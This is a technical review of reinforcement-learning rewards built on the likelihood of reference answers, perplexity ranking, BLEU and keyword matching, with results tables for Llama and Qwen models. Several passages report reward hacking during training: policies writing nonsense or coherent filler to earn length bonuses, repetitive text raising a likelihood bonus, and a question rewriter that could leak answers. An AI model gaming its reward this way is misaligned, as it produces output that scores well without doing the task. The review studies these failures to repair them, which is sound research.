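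Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three kinds of data with Llama 3.1 models. On held-out problems from MATH, where a program can check the answers, JEPO with four chains per problem matched reinforcement learning that used this check as the reward. With the 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO did slightly better, reaching about 70% accuracy. The multi-chain version also beat the plain log-probability reward.

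The second dataset, Numina, had about 22,000 training problems, and the checker could not check at least 40% of them because the answers were complicated expressions. JEPO could learn from all the problems. It ended up slightly more accurate than reinforcement learning with the checker, especially on the uncheckable problems, where a language model judged the answers. A combined method that used the checker's rewards when at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO otherwise, did well on both kinds of problem.

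The third dataset consisted of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did after the same number of passes through the data, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Without the supervised term, the likelihood levelled off at a lower value, whereas on MATH the best weight for this term was close to zero. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought for a short problem nearly contains the answer, while one for a proof is only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof.

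JEPO also failed on proofs when the log-probabilities were divided by the length of the answer. With several chains, this division changes their relative weights as well as the scale. In the 200-token example above, the better chain gets 99.6% of the supervised term without the division and 51% with it.

The proof results show that the policy assigns more probability to human-written proofs. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could write valid proofs, because even the strongest models at the time could not judge long proofs reliably.

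### Ranking chains by perplexity

*NOVER* extends the method to stories, translation and questions about social situations. It uses perplexity only to rank the chains for each prompt. For open-ended tasks, the best of eight chains gets a reward of 1, the next 0.875, and so on down to 0.125. For tasks with a single correct answer, only the best chain gets a reward. As in ArenaRL's tournaments, a near tie and a clear win produce the same difference in reward.

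The factor N in the perplexity formula grows with the length of the chain of thought, so if the reference answer is equally likely after two chains, the longer one gets the better perplexity. To counter this, *NOVER* adds an efficiency reward that credits a chain for every other chain that is longer and has a worse perplexity. A slowly updated copy of the policy calculates the perplexities.

These additions were meant to stabilise training. When the reward used only the ranks and correct formatting, the policy sometimes began to write long, garbled reasoning and sometimes shortened its chain of thought to little more than a keyword. The full method remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

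The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on some of the seven tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging the open-ended answers. The SFT version used the same training examples as NOVER. The instruct model is Qwen's own and had much more training.

| Model | Natural Reasoning | Social stories | Theory of mind | Translation | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 31.8% | 24.2% | 44.2% | 19.3% | 31.1% |
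| SFT | 27.5% | 37.9% | 57.1% | 23.3% | 38.9% |
| NOVER | 38.2% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 26.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen's instruct model | 29.9% | 67.7% | 65.2% | 23.5% | 46.4% |

NOVER beat SFT on all seven tasks, but SFT scored higher (29.7% against 23.4%) on a further test in which some questions had false premises. One might ask for a character's opinion of a film, for example, when that character had missed the conversation about it. SFT's training examples demonstrated how to decline such questions, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already samples, and the policy rarely declined.

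A variant for story writing replaced the chain of thought with a story and the reference answer with a set of writing criteria. The policy wrote a story and then an assessment of it, and the reward was higher when the criteria were more likely given the story. Accuracy on the social stories rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and people preferred the new stories on all the criteria. This variant needs no example stories, and it scores the text the user wants instead of the reasoning before it.

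### Planning the next chapter of a novel

In most of these experiments, the reference answer was no more than a few paragraphs long. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used whole chapters from 30 recent novels as references. The policy read a sketch of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter.

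A frozen copy of the starting policy calculated the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan. The improvement was

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5%. The reward was 0 for improvements below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. The thresholds are low because each plan affects thousands of tokens. A 1% improvement makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times as likely.

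The frozen copy also wrote the new chapters, so any benefit had to come from better plans. Gurung and Lapata trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,004 chapters and asked people who worked in creative writing to compare the results. The raters preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained policy's plans 64.7% of the time. They also preferred them 90% of the time to chapters from an SFT model trained to write chapters directly, but that model had overfitted the small dataset and often repeated itself.

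Each pair of methods received only 20 judgements, so the 64.7% could easily be due to chance. The improvement in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the raters' choices. This is about as strong as the correlation Böhm and colleagues found between ROUGE and ratings of summaries, although the two tasks are quite different. ROUGE-L hardly distinguished the methods in this experiment, with an F1 of 0.11 for both the trained and the untrained plans. In early tests, raters almost always preferred the novelists' own chapters to the generated ones.

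A vague plan can also slightly lower a chapter's perplexity. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) builds on the same reward but adds a comparison with another chapter chosen at random. A remark that the chapter is interesting would help about equally with any chapter, so the comparison should favour specific plans.

### Credit for individual reasoning tokens

All these rewards give one number to a whole chain of thought, so a wrong step in a successful chain gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Piao and Park's GeneralThinker, published in May 2026, is designed to correct this by starting with the log-probability reward and then adjusting the advantage of each reasoning token.

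To calculate the adjustment, the software puts the reference answer into the prompt and measures how probable each token of the existing chain now is. It subtracts the token's log-probability under the starting policy, which has not seen the answer. A token that becomes more probable once the answer is known probably fits that answer. The software then converts these differences into weights between −1 and 1 and calculates

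token's advantage = A + 0.1 × |A| × weight

where A is the advantage of the whole chain. If A is 1.5, the tokens' advantages lie between 1.35 and 1.65, so the adjustment can never turn credit into blame.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 21,000 questions with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and science tests and on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

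| Reward | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Binary verification | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log-probability, token adjustments without limits | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The log-probability reward matched binary verification in mathematics and science and beat it on all four general tests, by an average of 1.8 points. The benefit of the token adjustments is less certain. More than half of their gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a 40-question test on which GeneralThinker answered four more questions correctly than the model trained with the log-probability reward alone. On the general tests, the adjustments helped only when the coefficient in the formula was 0.1. At 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the averages were between 34.0% and 35.0%, below the 36.4% achieved with the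 plain log-probability reward.

Piao and Park also caution that the signal may not identify the tokens that led to the answer. A token can become more probable because it reveals the answer or matches the answer's format, even if it contributes nothing to the reasoning.

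## Where likelihood rewards work and where they fail

The groups that proposed likelihood rewards used different models, data and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same two models with nearly all of these rewards, on short and long reference answers. On short answers, the rewards did about as well as binary verification. On long answers, the best of them only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the models almost entirely stopped reasoning.

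### Short answers

The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of the four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain mathematics problems with short answers. The policy generated 32 chains of thought per problem, and RLOO computed the advantages. The baselines were binary verification, which checked for an exact match and gave a small reward for correct formatting, and SFT on the answers alone. The table shows the results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two runs for the reinforcement learning methods.

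| Training | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity of reference answer | Chain of thought, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 | 327 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 | 5 |
| Binary verification | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 | 321 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 | 320 |
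| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 | 299 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 | 303 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, so a length of 5 means no reasoning at all.

With greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards did slightly better than binary verification in 14 of 16 comparisons across both models and both datasets, by up to 3.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the policy generated only four chains per problem. In those runs, which also included JEPO, the likelihood rewards did better in 10 of 20 comparisons. It is therefore safer to conclude that they match binary verification than that they beat it.

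When the policy sampled its answers instead, log-probability did much worse than sequence probability. To see why, suppose that after some piece of reasoning, three answers remain possible, and they are correct 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Average sequence probability is highest if the policy always gives the first answer. Average log-probability is highest if the policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because it heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the correct answer. Greedy decoding picks the first answer in both cases and is right 60% of the time. Sampling is also right 60% of the time under the first policy, but only 44% under the second.

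The same difference explains the perplexities. A perplexity of 2.21 corresponds to a typical token probability of 45%, and one of 13.87 to a probability of 7%. Binary verification penalizes a wrong answer equally whether or not the policy was confident in it. On DeepScaleR, it raised Qwen's greedy accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%, while the perplexity of the reference answers rose from 13.1 to 34.9.

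Tang and colleagues found that the plain log-probability reward did worse than JEPO on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this was because that study generated its test answers by sampling. In their own runs, the two methods did about equally well with greedy decoding, but JEPO was 3.5 to 6.2 points better with sampling. They did not think this gain justified JEPO's extra complexity.

### Long answers

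The other two datasets have about 50,000 training examples each. One contains mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, and the other, Alpaca, contains general instructions with mostly long answers. No program could check these answers, so the team measured the perplexity of held-out reference answers. The policy generated four chains per prompt, and training used no KL penalty.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca | Chain of thought, Llama on proofs |
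|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 | 474 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 5 |
| Sequence probability | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 9 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 3.06 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 34 |

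The policy learned nothing about proofs when sequence probability was the reward. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so every chain gets almost no reward. On Alpaca, the same reward helped Qwen a little and made Llama worse. Yu and colleagues add that a longer answer is more likely to contain a very improbable token, which can dominate the product. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also considers log-probability the more practical choice for long references.

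The other rewards only matched SFT's perplexity. With the log-probability reward, Llama's chain of thought on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. Without a chain of thought, training on the reference answer is SFT with extra compute spent on sampling. The study measured quality on these datasets only by perplexity, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the outputs of any of these policies.

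### Why the chain of thought disappears

Using log-probability as the reward shortened the chains of thought on both the mathematics problems and the long-answer tasks, but they recovered later in training only on the mathematics problems.

The initial shortening has a fairly well-supported explanation. The starting policy gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after its own chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, longer chains tended to be followed by a lower log-probability for the reference answer. This held for Llama on both MATH and proofs. RLOO compares only chains for the same problem, so it pushes the policy towards shorter ones. The correlation was slightly positive when chains from all the proof problems were pooled, which would have hidden the effect.

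On MATH, the correlation within problems was slightly positive when the team used the probability of the answer instead of its logarithm. This agrees with the training runs, in which rewarding sequence probability did not shorten the chains.

It is less clear why the chains don't recover on long answers. One hypothesis is that long chains take longer to learn, because it is harder to work out which of their many tokens helped. Short chains would then do better at first, and long ones would catch up later. But this doesn't explain why sequence probability caused no shortening on MATH. Another hypothesis is that a long answer lets the model reason internally as it writes, while a short answer requires written reasoning beforehand. The team suggests testing this on answers of intermediate length, but has not done so.

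### Attempts to keep the reasoning

The team tried three repairs. The first was a stronger KL penalty. The second was a length penalty, added to the reward:

r × min(length of the chain − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 300 tokens, a 200-token chain loses 100r and a 400-token chain loses nothing. The team tried thresholds from 100 to 500 and set r so that the penalty roughly cancelled what the policy had gained by shortening its chains. Both fixes kept the chains longer, but the log-probability of the reference answers fell accordingly.

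The third repair was a warm start that first trained the model to write reference answers after its own sampled chains of thought, without training the chains themselves. Llama's chains on proofs then settled at 100 to 200 tokens during reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that the starting policy was simply not used to writing such answers after a chain of thought. Even so, perplexity stayed close to that of SFT.

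Reasoning can also collapse under a binary reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about content at Netflix, using human judgements as the correct labels. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on deciding whether users' queries were sensitive. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the two labels.

| Reward | Macro-F1 | Length in tokens |
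|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.805 | about 300 |
| Correct label | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Correct label, bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Correct label, penalty below a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Correct label, length bonus only if correct | 0.851 | about 980 |

When every token earned a reward, the model wrote nonsense up to the maximum length. The penalty for falling below a target length, which has the same form as the one Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, led the model to write coherent filler before guessing. Only the bonus for correct answers made the longer reasoning useful. That fix doesn't carry over directly to proofs or essays, because there is no check to decide which chains should get the bonus. A developer could give it only when a chain makes the reference answer more likely than it is without one, but neither group tried this.

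### The conflict with JEPO's results

Tang and colleagues reported that JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than SFT did, while in the later study the two methods gave them equal likelihood. Both studies used proofs from the same collection and four chains per problem, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 billion | 8 and 70 billion |
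| Problems per update | 8 | 128 and 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.001 |
| JEPO compared with SFT | equal | better |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also note that the earlier runs were about ten times as long. They conclude that JEPO may work on long answers, but only with far more compute than reinforcement learning needs on short ones. This is plausible, since larger batches make the gradient less noisy, and a lower learning rate gives useful reasoning more time to develop before the policy stops producing it. But the larger models may also have written better plans for their proofs from the start. Neither study varied model size, batch size and training length separately, so the cause is still unknown.

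Tang and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of passes through the data, which favours JEPO because it uses more compute per pass. But they also report that JEPO levelled off at a better likelihood, so more passes of SFT would probably not have closed the gap.

### Correct answers in other words

A likelihood reward can penalize reasoning that leads to a paraphrase of the reference answer, although it can't penalize the paraphrase directly because it doesn't score the policy's own answer. For example, if the reference proof works by contradiction and the policy plans a valid proof by induction, the plan makes the reference proof less likely. The plan may therefore earn less reward than a vague one that would fit any proof.

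Tang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Giving credit for every correct answer would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them, which is rarely possible. They therefore think ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage where a good checker exists.

Getting answers right and making the reference answers more likely are different goals. In one of their experiments, on problems from the Numina collection, training with an automatic checker raised test accuracy but did not make the reference answers more likely. They suggest that the policy learned to give other, equivalent answers. Overconfidence could also explain this result, because binary verification made the reference answers less likely for Qwen on DeepScaleR, where the checker accepted only exact matches and so did not reward equivalent answers written differently.

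Using a single reference answer seems to do little harm when answers are short, since training VeriFree on several equivalent answers helped only slightly. Rule-based checkers also reject many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a review by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that they recognised on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. None of these studies measured the harm for long answers, which can be correct in far more ways.

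### Style and content

Most of the tokens in a long reference answer hardly depend on the reasoning before it. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that, in reference answers from several fields, typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens changed noticeably in likelihood with the chain of thought. In a dataset of legal contracts, the share was often below 1%. The other tokens were mainly function words, standard phrases and facts that the model could predict anyway.

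Tokens that don't fit the policy's style also cause problems for log-probability rewards. If a chain of thought lowers the probability of an unusual word from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the reward falls by 2.3, the same amount as when the probability of a decisive word drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The first change is negligible and mostly noise, but the second may show that the reasoning went wrong.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the policy revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. They sampled 16 outputs for one prompt and ranked them by hand, and the likelihood reward agreed only weakly with their ranking. In one chain of thought, the policy correctly recognised that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, but left out the section numbers. In another, it gave up on the task. The second got the higher reward because the first had made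 a single token, the number "2", less likely. Since this is one prompt and the team's broader evidence on ranking comes from a simulation, the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

The repair gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between chains. A token's weight is proportional to exp(ωσ), where σ is the standard deviation of its probability across the chains for one prompt and ω sets the strength of this emphasis. In a 200-token answer where one token has a σ of 0.3 and all the others have a σ of 0.01, that token has 0.5% of the weight in a plain average and 8.4% with ω = 10. The method also limits very high and very low probabilities, so that changes at either extreme have no effect.

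Improvements in likelihood can also come from style alone. Tang and colleagues saw a sharp early improvement in every run on proofs, including SFT, and attributed it to the models learning the right format. On Alpaca, SFT lowered Llama's perplexity from 3.85 to 2.56 without any reasoning, and some of that gain probably came from learning how the dataset's answers are worded.

A related failure arises because the reward doesn't depend on the answer the policy writes. In the paragraph-revision task, Xu and colleagues found groups of outputs in which no answer made any meaningful revision. The chains of thought still differed slightly in how likely they made the reference, and GRPO turned these differences into clear advantages. Training eventually collapsed. To prevent this, they have the starting policy write a few yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and they discard a group if too few of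 its answers meet them. With this check and the weighted reward, their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on four datasets and reached comparable performance up to two or three times faster.

### Stating the answer without working it out

A chain of thought that states the correct answer makes the reference very likely, whether or not the policy has worked the answer out. The policy doesn't see the reference while it writes the chain, so it can state the answer without working it out only by guessing or remembering it. It would be most likely to guess on easy problems, and to remember answers to problems that training repeats many times.

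There is no direct evidence that likelihood rewards teach a model to give its answer early, and the chain lengths in the MATH experiment are some evidence against it. After training with log-probability rewards, Llama's chains were still about 300 tokens long, and Qwen's had grown from 222 to 381. A model that had learned to answer early would probably have written shorter chains, although it could also have added padding after an early answer.

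Tang and colleagues suspect that, when answers are short, weighting the supervised part of the gradient heavily leads the policy to memorise the reference answer even when the reasoning before it is poor. A small weight worked better on MATH, which fits this suspicion, but they did not examine the reasoning chains to confirm it.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) guards against a similar shortcut. It describes a model that rewrites questions to make them easier for a second model to solve. The rewriter could cheat by putting the answer into the question, so its reward includes a penalty if the rewrite makes the answer's perplexity fall too sharply, a change that would increase a likelihood reward.

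### What the policy already finds likely

Likelihood rewards also depend on the starting policy because it generates the chains of thought and supplies the probabilities that score them. The clearest evidence is that sequence probability failed on proofs, where the starting probabilities were too small to learn from. The collapse of the chain of thought is further evidence, since it began with the starting policy's tendency to answer directly, and a warm start made it less severe.

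Gupta and Joshi conclude that rewards a model generates for itself, for example by taking a majority vote among its own answers, are limited by the probabilities it already assigns to those answers. A likelihood reward is less restricted because the reference answer adds outside information. With log-probability, the supervised part of the gradient can train the policy to give answers it would never have sampled. It doesn't help with the reasoning in this way, because the policy has to produce a useful reasoning chain before training can reinforce it. NOVER's weak results on questions with false premises showed this limit.

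### Rewarding the likelihood of the policy's own response

All the rewards so far measure the likelihood of a fixed text that the policy did not write. If the reward is instead the likelihood of the policy's own response, the policy can raise the reward by writing more predictable text.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested such a reward in October 2026. They were studying prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. Training on the check alone teaches models to meet the constraints while neglecting the request. To counter this, the team added a bonus to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint:

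0.1 × exp(average log-probability per token)

A frozen copy of the starting policy calculated the probabilities given the request without its constraints. The idea was that a response that ignores the request should be unlikely.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10. The last row shows the results with the team's repair.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
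|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint check | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check and limited bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The likelihood bonus made the responses more probable but even worse than those from training with the check alone. They became long and repetitive. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% in the starting policy's responses to 18% after training with the bonus.

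Repetition raises the reward because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. For example, a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1.5 earns a bonus of 0.022. If the policy adds 300 tokens of repetition with an average of −0.05, the overall average rises to −0.41 and the bonus to 0.066. BARTScore rewarded repeated words for the same reason. Repetition doesn't help a policy trained on the likelihood of a reference answer, because the scored text is fixed.

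The repair, called CALIF, uses likelihood as a limit instead of a target. Before training, the starting policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two responses, again given the request alone, set a lower and an upper limit. A response between the limits that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1. A response below the lower limit gets only the reward from the check, and a response above the upper limit gets no reward.

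Across five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of prompts whose constraints were met from 27.0% to 34.6%, while average quality barely changed, from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on the check alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. Yoon and colleagues also removed each limit separately for Qwen3-1.7B. Without the upper limit, responses grew to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51. Without the lower limit, responses shrank to 106 tokens and quality fell to 2.16, the same as with no bonus.

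## BLEU, reward models and imitation compared on open-ended instructions

A developer can compare the policy's own answer with a long reference, as translation researchers did with BLEU, instead of measuring how likely the reference is. Strong language models can now write a reference for almost any instruction at little cost, so *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU as a reward on general instructions, comparing it with a reward model and with SFT on the same references.

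### BLEU and people's choices between answers

Chang and colleagues first measured how often the answer that people prefer has the higher BLEU score. They took 889 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and left out ties. Several language models wrote references for each instruction. With more than one reference, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them.

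With five references, BLEU matched users' preferences on 74.2% of the pairs, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model also did slightly better than BLEU, though Chang and colleagues still give two figures for it in the latest version of the paper (October 2025), 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results.

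Agreement depended on the source of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which was worse than picking the longer answer. One from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across all sources, agreement tended to be lower when the lengths of the references and answers differed more (correlation −0.78).

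Chang and colleagues suspect that long references contain so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty, which multiplies the score of an answer shorter than the reference by a factor below 1, may also contribute. Suppose one answer has 100 words and another has 120. Against a 160-word reference, the factor for the longer answer is 1.3 times the factor for the shorter one. Against a 450-word reference it is 2.1 times as large, so BLEU comes closer to ranking the answers by length alone.

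BLEU can reward correct formatting as well as content. One prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the answer as a JSON object. Two responses correctly answered yes, but the one in JSON scored 8.7 and the one in plain prose scored 2.7. In a sample of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

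Chang and colleagues standardized the BLEU and reward model scores, subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then averaged them. The average matched human preferences more often than either score alone, which suggests that the two scores' errors only partly overlap.

Ranking answers during GRPO training is harder, however, because they all come from one policy, while the answers in a Chatbot Arena pair come from different models. In OpenAI's summarisation study, ROUGE's agreement with people fell to chance level when both summaries came from the best policy. Nobody has measured whether BLEU's agreement with people on instructions falls similarly.

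### Training on the hardest prompts

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the public Tulu 3 collection. Each prompt had a reference of at most 512 tokens. People wrote 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. For training, the team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting policy's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the policy with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt, each up to 512 tokens, and using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward.

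The starting policies were base models without their developers' instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B could barely answer chat prompts, so it first went through SFT on the whole pool. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, all scored by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
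| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruct model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU as the reward scored within 1.3 points of training with the reward model. A random reward brought no meaningful improvement, so the gain must have come mainly from what BLEU measures. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BLEU produced about 60% of the reward model's gain. On Llama, one pass of SFT did better than training with either BLEU or the reward model.

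The comparison with SFT depends on whether training is matched by passes over the data or by steps. Each GRPO step used four prompts and each SFT step used 32, so one pass over the data took 1,250 GRPO steps but only about 156 SFT steps. When SFT also ran for 1,250 steps, or about eight passes, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched or beat the reward model. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two kinds of training is strictly fair. But SFT needs no sampling, so it uses less compute even at equal steps, and these results give no clear reason to prefer BLEU to imitating the same references.

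Much of BLEU's success depended on the choice of prompts. In smaller runs, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts and 33.4 for the 1,000 easiest, which was below its starting score. Choosing prompts by BLEU score did not put the reward model at a disadvantage. Training with the reward model on the 5,000 prompts it had scored lowest brought Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8, almost the same as with the prompts chosen by BLEU.

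The next table compares rewards and references on the 1,000 hardest prompts.

| Reward | References written by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Tulu 3 sources | 45.3 |
| BLEU | five sources together | 44.2 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| BERTScore | five sources together | 44.2 |
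| Reward model | none needed | 44.1 |
| BLEU and reward model combined | Tulu 3 sources | 43.9 |

Training with Gemini's references barely improved the policy. They averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write only 512, so it could rarely avoid the brevity penalty. References from the small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. A reward's agreement with people poorly predicted the trained policy's score. The correlation between the two was 0.34 across the five language models that wrote references, but five is far too few to distinguish that value from zero. The combined reward had also agreed with people more often than BLEU or the reward model alone, but training with it produced no better a policy than training with either one.

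Requiring a chain of thought before each answer lowered the result of training with BLEU from 45.3 to 38.6, although those runs also used smaller batches and a higher length limit.

### Factuality and human judgement

A policy could match a reference's phrases while getting its facts wrong. Chang and colleagues checked for this with VeriScore, which extracts the factual claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results. The score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, which is capped for each dataset.

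| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0 | 81.6 | 51.4 |
| Reward model | 60.7 | 87.0 | 50.5 |
| BLEU | 60.5 | 89.0 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained policy did best on two datasets and tied with the reward model's policy on FreshQA, where its answers were about half as long. On all three datasets, a larger share of its claims had support, with 64% against 56% on FreshQA. But VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained policy named Kane Tanaka, gave an incorrect birth date and wrongly said that she was still alive in October 2023. It still earned credit for saying, for example, that she had lived through the Second World War.

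Two of the paper's authors also compared answers from the BLEU-trained policy and the policy trained with the reward model on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, counting ties in its favour. The other policy's answer won outright 39 times with one annotator and 57 times with the other, or in 96 of the 240 judgements. Both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 prompts, so there was at least one tie on each of the other 57, and the BLEU-trained policy can have won at most 87 judgements. The policies seem roughly equal, with no sign that people preferred the BLEU-trained one.

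Models trained with either reward also often opened their answers with a stock word, though neither reward obviously encourages this. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the policy trained with the reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so it adds little to the BLEU score. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining.

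### Scoring only the words that matter

BLEU gives a connecting phrase as much credit as a key fact. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward called RLVRR that scores an answer against only selected parts of the reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer should cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the text.

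During training, the software lists the keywords for each key point in the order they occur in the reference, and does the same for the policy's answer. The score for the point is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two lists, divided by the length of the longer list. If the reference has "apologise, delay, new date" and the answer has "delay, apologise, new date, new date", the longest common subsequence has two items and the longer list has four, so the score is 0.5. The content reward is the average score over all key points, using the best match among three references for each point.

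The other half is a style reward. GPT-4o-mini writes and weights three to six short Python functions for each reference. These functions check features such as length, headings and bullet points, and the policy's answer earns the weights of the checks it passes. Computing either half doesn't require running a language model during training.

Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with BLEU, SFT and other methods on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks. RLPR is the mean token probability reward, and the reward model is the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

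| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

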